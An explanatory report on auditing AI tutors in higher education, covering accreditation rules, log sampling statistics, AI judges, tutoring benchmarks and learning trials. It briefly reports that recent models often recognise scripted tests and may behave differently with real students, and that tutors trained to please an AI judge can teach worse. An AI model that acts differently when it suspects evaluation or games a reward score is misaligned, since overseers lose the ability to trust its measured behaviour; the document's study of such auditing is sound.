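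The rule also tells accreditors to examine universities' policies on intellectual diversity and academic freedom, and most of the public argument has been about this part. NPR's *Trump proposed a 'secret weapon' to police colleges* (2026) connects the rule to a 2023 campaign speech in which Donald Trump pledged to reclaim universities from the "radical left". *Trump Finalizes Accreditation Overhaul, Raising Concerns of Politicized Oversight* (Blake, 2026) reports that critics fear the government will use accreditation as leverage over universities, while Kent says that the old accreditors acted as a "cartel" and that the rule will redirect them towards student success. Dozens of higher education groups had objected that the draft lowered the standards for new accreditors and threatened peer review.

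Two less noticed provisions matter more for AI tutors. One lets accreditors apply alternative standards to new models of education, provided that the goals are equivalent and the institution shows students will not be harmed. An accreditor could use this to demand evidence before it approves an AI-taught course. The other provision requires accreditors to try to reduce unnecessary barriers to innovative teaching and faster degrees, and a university could cite it to complain that the accreditor was asking for too much.

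### When a university buys in teaching

Universities already pay outside organisations to teach for them. The New England Commission of Higher Education (NECHE), one of the former regional accreditors, has had a policy on this since 1997, last edited in February 2026. Its *Policy on Contractual Arrangements Involving Courses and Programs* starts from the principle that an accredited university is responsible for anything done in its name.

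The university must sign a written agreement and work out what share of the programme the outside organisation will provide. If that organisation is not itself eligible for federal student aid, the share determines what happens next:

| Share that the outside organisation provides | What the university must do |
|---|---|
| 25% or less | Notify NECHE within 30 days of entering the agreement |
| More than 25% but less than 50% | Get NECHE's approval |
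| 50% or more | Do without federal student aid for the programme, even if NECHE approves |

If a company teaches two of the ten equal courses in a certificate, the university notifies NECHE. If the company teaches three, NECHE has to approve the arrangement. If it teaches five, students can't use federal aid to pay for the certificate. A university that is on probation, or that NECHE has recently penalised, needs approval for even the smallest share.

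Other American accreditors of whole institutions must apply much the same limits, because federal regulations set the thresholds. The Department of Education's new rule keeps those thresholds and gives an accreditor 90 days to decide on a complete application, or 180 if significant circumstances call for a fuller review.

Real contracts are harder to measure than the certificate. NECHE counts curriculum design, teaching, supervision of teaching, student assessment and programme administration. Its policy gives no weights for combining them and refers universities to federal guidance. A company that runs an online degree might recruit the students, host the course pages and provide technical help while university staff teach. It would then be involved in every course but provide little of the teaching.

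The policy's more demanding part applies whatever the share. The university must have staff who are qualified to review the content of the bought-in courses, and it must put those courses through its normal approval procedures. It must also keep control of:

- advertising and recruitment
- admissions
- the appointment of teaching staff
- the content and rigour of courses
- the evaluation of student work
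- the award of credits and degrees

NECHE expects the university both to have control under the contract and to have the capacity to exercise it. The contract has to explain how the university's academics will periodically review the courses, how either side can end the agreement, how students are protected if it ends, and whom students can hold legally liable if they don't get what they were promised. NECHE and its visiting teams can ask to see the contract.

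These protections are sensible, and several would suit an AI tutor well. But the policy gives the accreditor access to the contract and does not cover the outside organisation's own teaching records. With a human teaching company, a visiting committee can make up for this by watching a class or talking to the teachers. With an AI tutor, the vendor usually holds the conversations and test results needed to answer the same questions.

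### An AI tutor in place of the weekly seminar

Suppose an economics course at a NECHE-accredited university has two hours of lectures and a one-hour seminar each week. In the seminar, a teacher goes over problems and answers questions. The university then licenses an AI tutor and cancels the seminars. Students now spend that hour working through the same problems with the tutor, while the lecturer still lectures and marks the exams.

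The first question is whether the university has bought instruction or a tool. Neither NECHE's policy nor the federal draft's list of changes that need approval specifies how to treat teaching software.

The university could fairly argue that the tutor is a tool. Its own staff set the syllabus, choose the problems and mark the exams, and nobody from the vendor ever meets a student. Textbooks also explain economics, and universities don't usually treat their publishers as teaching partners. McGraw Hill's tools reach over 11 million users through Canvas alone, so an accreditor that counted all such products as outsourced teaching would have to handle a very large number of notifications.

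The opposite case is that the tutor does a teacher's work. NECHE lists the covered services by activity, starting with instruction, and does not require a person to perform them. The tutor explains, asks questions and responds to each student's mistakes, which the seminar teacher did and a textbook can't do. The university has also removed the human alternative, so students can't treat the software as optional. This reading fits the policy's purpose better, but a university would probably adopt the other one because it involves less work, unless its accreditor told it not to.

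For a single course, it makes only a limited difference whether the tutor counts as instruction or as a tool. Suppose a degree consists of 40 equal courses and the tutor replaces one third of the class time in one of them. Measured by class time, the vendor then provides about 0.8% of the degree. If the tutor counts as instruction, the university has to notify NECHE and keep a contract that NECHE can ask to see. If it counts as a tool, the university doesn't have to do anything until its next review, which could be years away. Either way, nobody outside the university has to examine the tutor before students use it.

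The university would need approval only if it replaced the seminars in more than 30 of the 40 courses with the tutor. At 30 courses, the vendor's share would be exactly 25%, which still requires only notification. Replacing every seminar in the degree would bring the share to 33%, well below the level at which students lose federal aid.

Under the current rules, Penn Hill Group explains, a university in good standing must report a change in a programme's method of delivery, or changes that add up to 25% or more of the programme. A university that gave most of its seminars to an AI tutor might well have to report that, whether or not the tutor counted as outsourced instruction. The new rule will soon remove this safeguard by dropping both items from the federal list. A new programme will still need approval if its method of delivery differs significantly from what the university offered before.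 A university would therefore need permission to launch an AI-taught degree, but might not need it to convert an existing degree a few seminars at a time.

Accreditors can close this gap themselves. The federal list is a minimum, so NECHE or any other accreditor could require universities to seek approval before software replaces scheduled teaching. The accreditor would have to show that the requirement was not an unnecessary barrier to innovation. It could reasonably argue this because so little is known about AI tutors that work without a human.

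#### What a visiting committee could ask

At the next review, the committee could raise the subject in several ways. Under the new rule, accreditors are expected to evaluate whether a university has enough qualified teachers and regularly assesses their performance. If the tutor counts as a tool, the economics course has fewer teachers than before, and the committee could ask whether there are still enough. If the tutor counts as instruction, the committee could ask who has assessed its performance and how.

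NECHE's demand for control over content and rigour is the hardest for the university to meet. With human seminar teachers, the head of department could sit in on a class, tell a teacher to stop giving away the answers, and expect the change to last. With the tutor, the department can probably choose the course material and perhaps some of the instructions. But if the vendor changes the underlying model in the middle of term, the tutor may start giving away answers again without anyone at the university deciding that it should. A university that can neither prevent nor detect such a change would struggle to show that it has the capacity for control. Whether it can do either depends largely on its contract with the vendor.

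Student complaints are another possible source of evidence, since accreditors have to look at the institution's record of them. A student confused by her seminar teacher would complain to the department. If an AI tutor confuses her, she may press a thumbs-down button in the chat window, which sends the complaint to the vendor instead.

#### Can a tutor supply "regular and substantive interaction"?

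If the university taught the economics course online, it would face a stricter test. Federal law defines distance education partly by "regular and substantive interaction" between students and instructors. An online course without such interaction generally counts as a correspondence course, for which federal aid is more restricted.

To be substantive, the interaction must engage students in teaching, learning and assessment and include at least two of five activities:

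- direct instruction
- feedback on a student's work
- answers to questions about the course content
- group discussion of the content
- another teaching activity that the accreditor has approved

An AI tutor can do at least the second and third of these in any ordinary sense of the words. But the interaction has to be with an instructor, whom federal regulations define as an individual who is responsible for delivering the course content and meets the accreditor's requirements for teaching staff. Software doesn't fit that definition, and the amendments listed in the Department of Education's draft don't change it.

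The regulations do count interactive computer-assisted instruction as "academic engagement", which is evidence that a student is taking part in a course. An hour with an AI tutor can therefore show that the student was studying, but it can't replace contact with an instructor.

Without seminars, the online course may still have enough interaction to qualify if the lecturer teaches live at set times, answers questions, and gives feedback on assignments. But if the lectures are recorded and the seminars were the only scheduled contact, replacing the seminars with the AI tutor would leave students with no regular interaction.

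The rules also require the university to monitor each student's engagement and to have an instructor step in promptly when a student needs help. The tutor could help with this if the vendor let lecturers read its conversations with students. A lecturer who read the logs each week might notice that 12 students had misunderstood the same idea about prices, and could arrange a live session for them. She would learn more about their difficulties than she could in a crowded seminar.

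## What can be learned from reading an AI tutor's conversations?

An accreditor can review a university without reading anything its AI tutor told a student. An auditor with the logs could review the conversations themselves, using much the same method as an external examiner. She would draw a sample, judge each conversation against written criteria, compare her judgements with a colleague's and report the results.

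An examiner who reads the tutor's conversations can learn a good deal about the quality of its replies and, if she knows which students belong to which groups, about its fairness. She can't tell from the conversations whether students learned more than they would have without the tutor, because that requires a comparison with students who didn't use it.

### From a term's logs to a report

Students on an introductory programming course might have 40,000 conversations with their tutor in one term. The auditor first decides which of them count. She should include those that students abandoned after a single reply, since some students may have left because the reply was useless. She then uses a random number generator to select the conversations she will read, and the university removes the students' names.

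To judge them she needs a rubric, which is a written list of qualities with a description of good and bad performance on each. For the student whose loop left out the last number, the rubric might ask:

- Was everything the tutor told her true?
- Did the tutor identify her mistake, which was where the loop stopped?
- Did she still have something to work out for herself?
- Did she get a next step that she could act on?
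- Did the tutor stop asking questions once she understood?

A tutor that handed over corrected code would be accurate and would fix the mistake, but the student would have nothing left to work out. Another might ask vague questions about loops, leaving her with plenty to work out but no idea where to start. Judges who gave only an overall mark might give both tutors five out of ten, so the report should keep the scores separate.

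Two judges score every conversation independently before they discuss any of them. Their raw agreement can overstate how consistent their judgments are. If each judge finds a serious fault in 10 of 100 conversations, but they have only four of those in common, they agree about those four and the 84 that neither flagged, or 88% of the total. Two people who each flagged 10 conversations at random would agree about 82% of them on average.

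Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for agreement expected by chance. It divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible above chance, here (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.33. Perfect agreement would give 1 and chance agreement 0, so a score of 0.33 means these two judges' standards have little in common.

The two judges are likely to disagree. The external examiners whom Bloxham and Price studied often ranked work differently on its deeper qualities, and the quality of a hint is at least as debatable as that of an essay's argument. Calibration might help, as long as the judges practise on conversations outside the sample. If they still disagree, the report should give both judges' counts, because an average would hide the disagreement.

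### How many conversations are enough?

If a fault occurs in a share p of conversations, the chance that n randomly chosen conversations are all free of it is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a fault in 5% of conversations and a sample of 20, this is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%.

| Share of conversations with the fault | Chance of seeing it in 20 | Chance of seeing it in 300 | Number needed for a 95% chance |
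|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 5% | 64% | over 99.9% | 59 |
| 1% | 18% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 26% | 2,995 |

The last column is roughly 3 divided by the share. At five minutes a conversation, one judge would need about 25 hours to read 299 conversations and about 250 hours to read 2,995. A university might accept a fault that occurs in one conversation in a thousand, but on the programming course that fault would have occurred 40 times in a term.

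In the LearnLM trial in UK schools, there were five factual errors across 3,617 messages. An auditor who read 20 random drafts and judged them as the human tutors did would almost certainly have noticed the problems with pace and tone, but would have had less than a 3% chance of finding any of the factual errors.

A clean sample also proves less than people tend to assume. If 20 random conversations contain no faults, the auditor can be 95% confident only that the fault rate is below about 14%. With 299 clean conversations, she can be equally confident that it is below 1%. If she finds nine faulty conversations in a sample of 300, the estimated rate is 3%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 1.6% and 5.6%.

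These figures hold only if the judge recognises every fault she reads. If she notices only half of them, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − p/2)^n, and the number of conversations she needs to read for a fault that occurs in 1% of conversations doubles to 598. A judge who last studied economics ten years ago could easily miss a subtle error in an economics explanation, so a large sample doesn't make up for a judge's lack of subject knowledge.

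An auditor checking whether a tutor treats groups of students fairly needs a separate sample from each group. Suppose students who write in a second language have 10% of the conversations, and the tutor misunderstands them in one conversation in ten. The fault then affects 1% of all conversations, and an auditor sampling from everyone would need 299 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Sampling only from those students, she would need 29. She would also need a similar sample from other students, because the tutor might misunderstand them just as often.

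### Why the sample has to be random and current

The formula works only if every conversation had the same chance of selection. It would be sensible for an auditor to also read some conversations that students marked with a thumbs-down, because she could find faults faster that way. But she couldn't work out how common the faults are from those conversations, or from ones the vendor picked.

A less obvious mistake is to choose students at random and read everything they wrote. Reading 30 conversations from each of ten students isn't equivalent to reading 300 conversations chosen at random. Suppose the tutor fails one student in 20 in every conversation, perhaps because those students use screen readers. A random sample of ten students would include at least one of them only 40% of the time, while a random sample of 300 conversations would almost certainly include some of theirs.

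The sample is also evidence only about the version of the tutor that produced it. If the vendor changed the model halfway through term, about 150 of the 299 conversations would come from the new model. The auditor would have a 78% chance of seeing a fault that affects 1% of the new version's conversations, instead of 95%. If she sampled only from the first half of term, she would have no evidence about the version students now use.

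Vendors do make such changes. Toczauer, in *Why Schools Need to Ask Which AI Model Powers Their EdTech Tools*, calls model swaps routine and explains that no existing framework requires vendors to tell school districts about them. Courtney Allison is the chief academic officer of EdReports, a US nonprofit that reviews teaching materials. In *Study: EdTech Is Rushing AI Integration Before Proving It Works* (Apfel, 2026), she says that behind-the-scenes updates make it hard for schools to be sure a product works. Each log should therefore record which version of the model and instructions produced it. Without that record, an auditor who finds that faults doubled in November can't tell whether the tutor changed or the coursework got harder.

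### Real, scripted and simulated students

Real conversations are the best evidence of what happens to students, including the half-typed questions and lost tempers that no test designer would think of. But the auditor doesn't know what the student was thinking. A student who types "ok thanks" and leaves may have understood, or may have given up and asked a friend. The logs also leave out students who never opened the tutor. An auditor who wants to know how the tutor responds to a rare situation, such as a student in distress, might read thousands of conversations before finding one.

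In a scripted test, the auditor sends the tutor messages written in advance, so she can create rare cases on purpose and change one detail at a time. In *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?*, Borchers and Shou (2025) did this with 75 scenarios from an existing tutoring system. They removed pieces of context, such as the student's error, and checked whether the advice from three models changed accordingly. The models produced 1,350 pieces of advice in total. One of them, GPT-4o, followed instructions reliably but tended to give feedback that was too direct. The models are now old, but the method is still a good way to find out whether a tutor responds to the student or only to the topic.

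An auditor could test fairness in a similar way. She would send the same question in fluent English and with the errors of someone still learning the language, then compare the explanations. She should send each version many times, because the replies will vary.

A script can't adapt to the tutor's replies, so if the tutor asks an unexpected question, the next scripted message may make no sense. A script also covers only the problems its writer imagined. Recent models often identify a conversation as a possible test, so a tutor that behaves well in a scripted test may behave differently with a real student.

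In simulated conversations, a second language model plays the student and can continue for as long as the auditor likes. *DeepTutor* (2026), which presents a tutoring system and a test for it called TutorBench, shows how to describe the student in more detail than "beginner". TutorBench uses textbooks and research papers, grouped into 30 sets covering five broad disciplines. Each set has three learner profiles, which give the learner's background, reason for studying, and which topics the learner knows well, partly knows or doesn't know. Human reviewers checked the profiles and tasks.

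Simulation therefore gives the auditor a list of what the student doesn't understand, which she never has with real students. She can check whether the tutor found the gap, but not whether a real student with the same gap would have behaved the same way. A simulated student may read every word of a long explanation and answer politely, while a tired 18-year-old would skim it. Here the team that built the tutor also built the test, so a good result would be a reason for someone else to run a different test.

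Developers also use simulated students to train tutors. According to *The learner who does not learn* (2026), one line of research does this by rewarding the tutor when an AI judge approves of its teaching. The paper examines what happens when the reward is a score for adapting to the student, and warns that pursuing such a score can make tutoring worse. An auditor who used the same simulated students and judge as the vendor would mostly learn how well the training had worked. She should write at least part of her test herself and keep it from the vendor until the audit is over.

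### What the published tests measure

Researchers have published several tutoring benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that anyone can run on different models. Running them takes less work than reading logs, and they allow fair comparisons because every model is tested with the same student.

*MathTutorBench* (2025) covers multi-step problems in high school mathematics. All scoring is automatic, and some of it is done by a small model that the developers trained to prefer good teaching replies to poor ones. They found a trade-off between expertise, understanding and pedagogy, so a university shouldn't assume that the best model at mathematics is also the best at teaching it. Models also did worse as conversations got longer, but no conversation goes beyond ten turns, so the benchmark can't show how a tutor performs over an hour's session. Its developers intend it for choosing between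 models and say it doesn't replace studies of learning.

*MMTutorBench* (2025) tests mathematics tutoring with images as well as text. An AI judge gives each reply up to one point for each of six qualities: insight, formulating an operation, carrying it out, scope, brevity and coherence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 4.8 out of 6 and GPT-5 about 4.4. Most of the gap came from scope, where Gemini earned around 0.7 of the point and GPT-5 0.4. A university that saw only the totals would have thought the two fairly close and missed GPT-5's weakness in scope, which an instruction from the vendor might fix. Both companies have since released newer models, so the scores don't show how well a tutor bought today would perform.

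*TutorCaseBench* (2026) uses cases from published research to test how more recent models, acting as tutors, support students with challenging behaviour. The researchers ran 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, through a developer's connection with default settings. This is normal practice for a benchmark, but it means the results are about the underlying models, not deployed tutors. An auditor can reuse the cases but has to send them through the same page that students use.

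In *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025), educators read extracts from tutoring conversations without knowing whether a person or a model had written the tutor's part. Most thought the model matched the humans, and did better on several measures of teaching quality. *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (2025), which scored different tutors' replies to the same student mistakes, is slightly less favourable to the models. Expert human tutors consistently scored above average and novices clearly below it, while the stronger models came close to the experts. The experts' greatest advantage was in actionability, or giving the student something to do next, and the models were comparatively weak at it.

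Both studies suggest that a current AI tutor can write replies that experienced teachers respect. But language models are strongest at text. A human tutor sitting beside a student also notices when she has stopped writing, and a reader comparing transcripts can't give him credit for that.

### Can an AI do the judging?

Universities are unlikely to pay two experts to read 3,000 conversations a term. An AI judge could read all 40,000, and there is fairly good evidence that it would assess obvious cases competently.

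*Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026) tested an AI judge on scaffolding, the teacher's term for help that lets a student take the next step herself. The test used 550 pairs of replies from MathTutorBench's training data, in which people had labelled one reply in each pair as good scaffolding and the other as poor. The judge, GPT-5-mini, scored the good reply higher in 516 pairs (93.8%), the two replies equally in 32, and the poor reply higher in two. MathTutorBench's own scoring model was 84% accurate at telling expert teachers' replies from novices', but on a different set of replies.

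Telling a good reply from a poor one is easier than most of what an auditor has to do. The results are less impressive when the judge has to place replies on a scale. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* compared AI scores with those of eight people who had tutored mathematics, half of them undergraduates and half PhD students. In that 2026 paper, a correlation of 1 would mean that the AI and the humans put the replies in exactly the same order, and 0 would mean no relationship:

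| Quality | Rank correlation between AI and human scores |
|---|---|
| Overall | 0.71 |
| Caring | 0.79 |
| Usefulness | 0.54 |
| Sounding human | 0.53 |

The AI judge was thus much better at recognising a caring reply than a useful one. This is worrying for an audit, because a tutor can be warm and encouraging while explaining something badly. *The learner who does not learn* cites earlier research in which AI and expert judgements differed specifically on tasks that needed specialist knowledge. *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* likewise found that the model's standard of good tutoring didn't fully match the educators'.

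Adding a second AI judge may not help, because both could make the same mistakes. In *MMTutorBench*, two AI judges from different companies gave scores that correlated above 0.98 with each other, but the AI scores correlated only 0.725 with those of human experts. The lower figure is hard to interpret without knowing how closely the experts agreed with each other. If their scores correlated at around 0.75, the AI was almost as good as another expert, but if they correlated at 0.95, it was missing a lot.

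The sensible arrangement is to have the AI search the conversations for faults and people check its results. Suppose an AI judge flags 800 of the 40,000 conversations and human judges confirm a fault in 500 of those, hundreds of which they would have missed by reading only a sample. The humans then read 299 random conversations from the 39,200 that the AI passed and find no faults. They can be 95% confident that the AI missed faults in fewer than 1% of the 39,200. But 1% of 39,200 is 392, so the total number of faulty conversations could be anywhere between 500 and nearly 900.

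### What independent reviewers have done so far

Most outside reviews of AI teaching products have not tested the products. EdReports' *AI in K-12 Instructional Materials* (2026) examined what ten companies said publicly about their AI features and found that the research they cited often predated the AI. Only one of the ten offered third-party evidence that its AI features improved results, as Apfel reported. EdReports also found no standard way to compare products on whether their AI improves teaching. Existing certificates mostly cover matters such as privacy, safety and bias.

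The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US nonprofit, scored the public documents of more than 100 companies for openness. Route Fifty's *New tool aims to help schools vet AI tech in education* reports an average score of 4 out of 16 overall and 0.28 out of 2 for testing and evaluation. The companies may have tested their products and kept the results private, but Hannah Quay-de la Vallee, a technologist at the Center, pointed out that some may have nothing to publish because they never did meaningful tests.

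One review of AI learning tools took place in classrooms. Schwartz (2026), in Education Week's *New Project Identifies Strengths and Weaknesses*, covered a new portal that reports some bright spots among these tools and warns that other products could hurt students' achievement. The project appears to be the *AI in Action Learning Tour* by Instruction Partners, a nonprofit that helps school leaders improve teaching. The tour studied 20 products that students use directly, including ChatGPT, Claude and Khan Academy's tutor Khanmigo.

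For each product, its staff talked to the company's product team and to educators who used the product, then watched students use it. Over the 2025–26 school year they made 32 classroom observations in 16 school systems across seven states, and interviewed more than 50 teachers and 100 students. The resulting profiles describe what the AI, the teacher and the students do, along with users' opinions, any evidence of learning and the reviewers' view of the teaching.

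An observer in the room can see things that logs don't record, such as a student copying the tutor's answer without reading it, or a teacher stepping in when the software confuses someone, so the review is a useful check on how products fit into lessons. But it is unlikely to find uncommon faults. Thirty-two observations of 20 products average fewer than two each, and a problem that occurs in one lesson in ten would show up in two visits only 19% of the time. The review's three steps also don't include drawing a random sample of logs. Instruction Partners plans to study at least 20 more products this school year and to work with a research institution on the evidence that they are effective.

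Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, has come closer to testing products by their output. CSBA's *Research highlights areas of concern with AI teacher assistants* reports that the nonprofit tried several popular AI assistants for teachers and assessed their effectiveness, accuracy, bias and student safety. These assistants write lesson plans and similar material, so the results don't carry over directly to tutors. The nonprofit also rates underlying models, and Toczauer reports that it considers ChatGPT-5 and Gemini's school version high risk for minors and Claude moderate risk. Those ratings don't cover what a vendor builds around the model, and a school may not know which rating applies. Angela Chen, who teaches entrepreneurship at Stanford, reviewed 50 AI products for schools and found that four in five had never disclosed their model.

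After Common Sense Media's test of teacher assistants, Google turned off a shortcut for generating behaviour intervention strategies while it looked into the concerns, Education Week (2025) reported. MagicSchool, another of the companies whose products were tested, said it had been unable to replicate the findings. Common Sense Media could have been wrong, the product could have changed between the two attempts, or the model could have answered differently the second time. An auditor can prepare for this kind of dispute by running each test repeatedly and keeping a dated record of every message and reply, so that the vendor has to explain specific replies from its own product.

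## Who can show whether students learn more with the tutor?

Students can learn no more from an AI tutor than from a textbook, even when the tutor's explanations are accurate and patient. Following a worked solution is easier than solving a problem alone, and an hour spent with the tutor leaves an hour less for other study. A fair test therefore compares students who had the tutor with similar students who didn't, using an exam that everyone takes without AI.

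A university can show whether students learn more with the tutor, because it decides who gets the tutor, sets the exam and holds the marks. It doesn't need to see the vendor's data, inspect the model or read any conversations.

### How a university could run a trial

Suppose 800 students take an introductory economics course. The university gives the tutor to 400 of them, chosen at random, while the other 400 study as usual. At the end of term they all sit the same supervised exam, and the markers don't know who had the tutor. Because the choice was random, the two groups should be about equally able and motivated. If their average marks differ by more than chance would explain, the tutor is the likely cause.

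Many students without the tutor will use ChatGPT or something similar. The comparison is still useful, because a university deciding whether to pay for a tutor needs to know whether students learn more with it than they would otherwise. Shared logins would be more of a problem, because they would let students in the comparison group use the tutor, which would hide some of its effect.

Inconsistent marking matters less for comparing the two groups than for degree standards. If each marker takes the same share of each group's scripts, a harsh marker lowers both averages by about the same amount.

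The main difficulty is finding enough students. Researchers usually express an effect in standard deviations, a measure of how widely marks are spread. If the standard deviation on the economics exam is 12 marks, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations is 2.4 marks. A trial needs roughly 16/d² students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations. That is 400 students per group for an effect of 0.2 and 1,600 for an effect of 0.1. Few courses have enough students for a trial to detect the smaller effect, though a university can combine several courses or reduce the number needed by adjusting for students' earlier marks. The graduation and salary figures that accreditors collect are far too broad to reveal either effect.

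### One model, two tutors

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describe a trial of this sort at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. It involved nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes. The main analysis covers 839 of them, because it leaves out honours classes and students who didn't complete a survey. The school had already put students into ordinary classes at random, and the researchers then gave each class one of three ways to practise maths:

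- The control group used course books and notes.
- A second group also had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT.
- A third group had GPT Tutor, which looked the same but followed more detailed instructions.

Both chat tools ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, covering about 15% of the term's maths curriculum. In each session a teacher reviewed a topic, students practised problems, and then everyone took an exam without laptops or books. Every exam question closely resembled one of the practice problems. The practice and the exam both counted towards students' final grades, so they had a reason to try. Outside graders marked the work without knowing which group it came from.

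Adding the estimated effects to the control group's averages gives these scores out of 100:

| Group | Practice, with help | Exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 (48% higher) | 26.7 (17% lower) |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 (127% higher) | 31.7 (no clear difference) |

Anyone who judged GPT Base by the practice scores would have recommended it, but it left students worse prepared for the exam. They scored 17% lower than the control group, a difference of only 5.4 marks out of 100 because the exam was hard and the control group averaged 32. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) puts the loss at 0.19 standard deviations, which is moderate.

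GPT Tutor avoided the harm but produced no detectable gain. The margin of error runs from about three marks below the control group to two marks above it. Students using GPT Tutor more than doubled their practice scores but learned about as much as those who had worked from books.

#### Why the results differed

The difference came from the instructions. GPT Base was told to tutor the student and to follow the student's instructions carefully. Students most often asked "What is the answer?", and the model typically gave one. GPT Tutor was told to ask for the student's working first, to give hints in small steps and never to reveal the full solution. Its instructions also included the correct answer and the mistakes that teachers expected.

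GPT Base could have done harm by giving wrong answers or by giving students something to copy. The researchers gave it each of the 57 practice problems ten times, and it was right only 51% of the time. But its errors in reasoning on a practice problem had no detectable effect on marks for the matching exam question, which suggests that students weren't absorbing the reasoning. Students with GPT Tutor sent more messages and, over the four sessions, increasingly asked for help or attempted the problem themselves. The researchers concluded that students had used GPT Base as a "crutch".

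The researchers gave GPT Tutor the correct answers and instructed it not to reveal them. The trial tested these two safeguards only together, so it can't show how much each contributed. A current model would rarely get these problems wrong, so supplying the answers now matters less. The ban on revealing them still matters, because students can copy a correct answer without learning from it.

The exam marks alone showed the harm, but the researchers needed the chat logs to explain it. They had the logs because they built both tutors. If they had tested a vendor's tutor without its logs, they would have known that students did worse but could only have guessed why.

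Asking the students wouldn't have helped much. Those who used GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and those who used GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better in the exam than they would have without it. A vendor could therefore run an honest satisfaction survey and still give the wrong impression.

### A tutor that beat the class

*AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2024) compared an AI tutor with good classroom teaching rather than with books. In a Harvard undergraduate physics course, 194 students studied surface tension and fluid flow in consecutive weeks. The trial used a crossover design, in which each student learned one topic from the AI tutor and the other in class, so the researchers could compare the two methods using the same students.

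Students learned more from the tutor than from the class, and in less time. The class was a strong comparison because its students worked on problems instead of only listening. Harvard University (2024) quotes Kelly Miller, one of the researchers, describing the course as already "very, very well taught".

The trial is good evidence that a carefully designed tutor can introduce a topic well. It is much weaker evidence that one can replace a term of seminars, because it covered two lessons and measured learning immediately afterwards. The researchers recommended using the tutor for students' first encounter with difficult material, so that class time could go to advanced problems and group work. They designed the tutor for this course, so a university that buys a general product may not get the same result.

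### The evidence in late 2026

Until recently there were few good trials. The SCALE Initiative's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, a Stanford review published in March 2026, examined more than 800 papers and found 20 with strong causal evidence, meaning evidence that the tool itself changed the result. Fourteen of the 20 tested tools for students, none of them in an American school. In November, Walker, Fesler and colleagues added research published up to June, bringing the total to 52 papers. Of these, 42 test tools for students, and five of those 42 took place in American schools.

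In the largest of those five, Oreopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied 6,997 students in grades 6 to 8 who practised maths on a computer platform, with or without an AI tutor that gave hints and explanations. The tutor slowed students down, so they completed fewer questions, and it didn't improve their overall results on a later test. When the platform required three correct answers in a row before students could move on, those with the tutor did better on one practised item but not on the broader measure.

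Results from university trials are more mixed. Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates an unfamiliar technical topic to learn, and those who used AI knew more about it both immediately and a week later. But two semester-long trials found no significant gain in the final exam. In one, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave students in a discrete mathematics course an AI tutor, which improved their homework. In the other, Ozturk and colleagues (2026) sent personalised AI study messages to students in an online economics course with 28,833 undergraduates. The messages raised midterm marks slightly. Walker and colleagues conclude that there is still no evidence of long-term gains and little evidence about which students benefit most.

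Google has reported a clearer success. Google and Fab AI tested Gemini's Guided Learning feature for eight weeks with 1,423 students in grades 7 and 8 in Sierra Leone. Their maths scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations, or about three marks on an exam with a standard deviation of 12. Teachers set the objectives and led class discussions, so the result reflects both the AI and the changed lesson. Students who were already stronger at maths gained more, which matters to an auditor checking whether a tutor is fair.

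One of the new trials also complicates the advice to give hints instead of answers. Cao and colleagues (2026) gave 199 American college students feedback from GPT-5. Some immediately got the answer and an explanation, while others first got encouragement, prompts and hints. Those who got the answer immediately did better on the later test, although the Turkish trial might lead one to expect the opposite. Walker and colleagues suggest the content of the help may explain this, since teachers supplied GPT Tutor's guidance while an AI generated the hints in the newer trial.

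Judging a tutor by its conversations can mislead. A judge who gave credit for leaving the student something to work out would probably have preferred the chatbot that gave hints, but students learned less from it. Auditors therefore need learning trials partly to check their criteria for a good conversation.

#### What vendors offer as proof

Evidence about the products schools can buy is thinner. The ten companies EdReports examined include four of the largest American publishers of teaching materials, yet only one cited an outside evaluation of how its AI tool affected students' results. EdReports didn't ask the companies for more, so others may have evidence they haven't published. In some cases, results for an older product appeared on the page advertising its AI version.

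Bellwether's *Measuring Artificial Intelligence in Education* (2025) found that developers and schools mostly measure AI tools by what is easy to count, such as logins and hours saved. Common Sense Media had independently rated more than 2,800 educational technology products for their learning potential, but according to EdReports, Common Sense Media paused those ratings in January 2026 to concentrate on the risks of AI.

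### Results for the students who used it

Vendors often recommend a minimum amount of use and report results for students who reached it. NSSA cites research on 181,000 students who had access to a mathematics platform. Only 5% used it for the recommended 30 minutes a week, and 41% never logged on.

Suppose the vendor of such a platform reports that students who used it as recommended scored ten marks higher than the rest. Those students might already have been ten marks ahead, because keen students are more likely to do optional practice. Even if the platform caused the entire difference and did nothing for anyone else, the average gain across all the students offered it would be half a mark, because only one in twenty used it as recommended.

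Researchers avoid this mistake with an intention-to-treat analysis, which compares everyone who was offered the tutor with everyone who wasn't, whether or not they used it. In the Turkish trial, five class sessions didn't go as planned, for example because laptops arrived late, but Bastani and colleagues still counted the affected students in their original groups. Dropping them could have made the groups less comparable.

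A vendor could fairly object that software can't help students who never open it. A randomised trial can still estimate the gain for those who do. Suppose half the students offered a tutor use it, and the offered group averages one mark more than the control group. The users then gained about two marks on average, provided the offer had no effect on students who didn't use the tutor. But low use makes an effect much harder to detect. The trial needs four times as many students if half of them use the tutor as it would if everyone did, and 400 times as many if 5% use it.

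#### How the same usage can look good or bad

The low use that NSSA reported from trials in two American school districts can look quite different depending on how use is counted. In *Access is Not Enough*, Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 355 young children to use an AI reading platform either alone or with a human helper who encouraged them but didn't teach reading. The provider recommended using the platform for at least 30 minutes a week.

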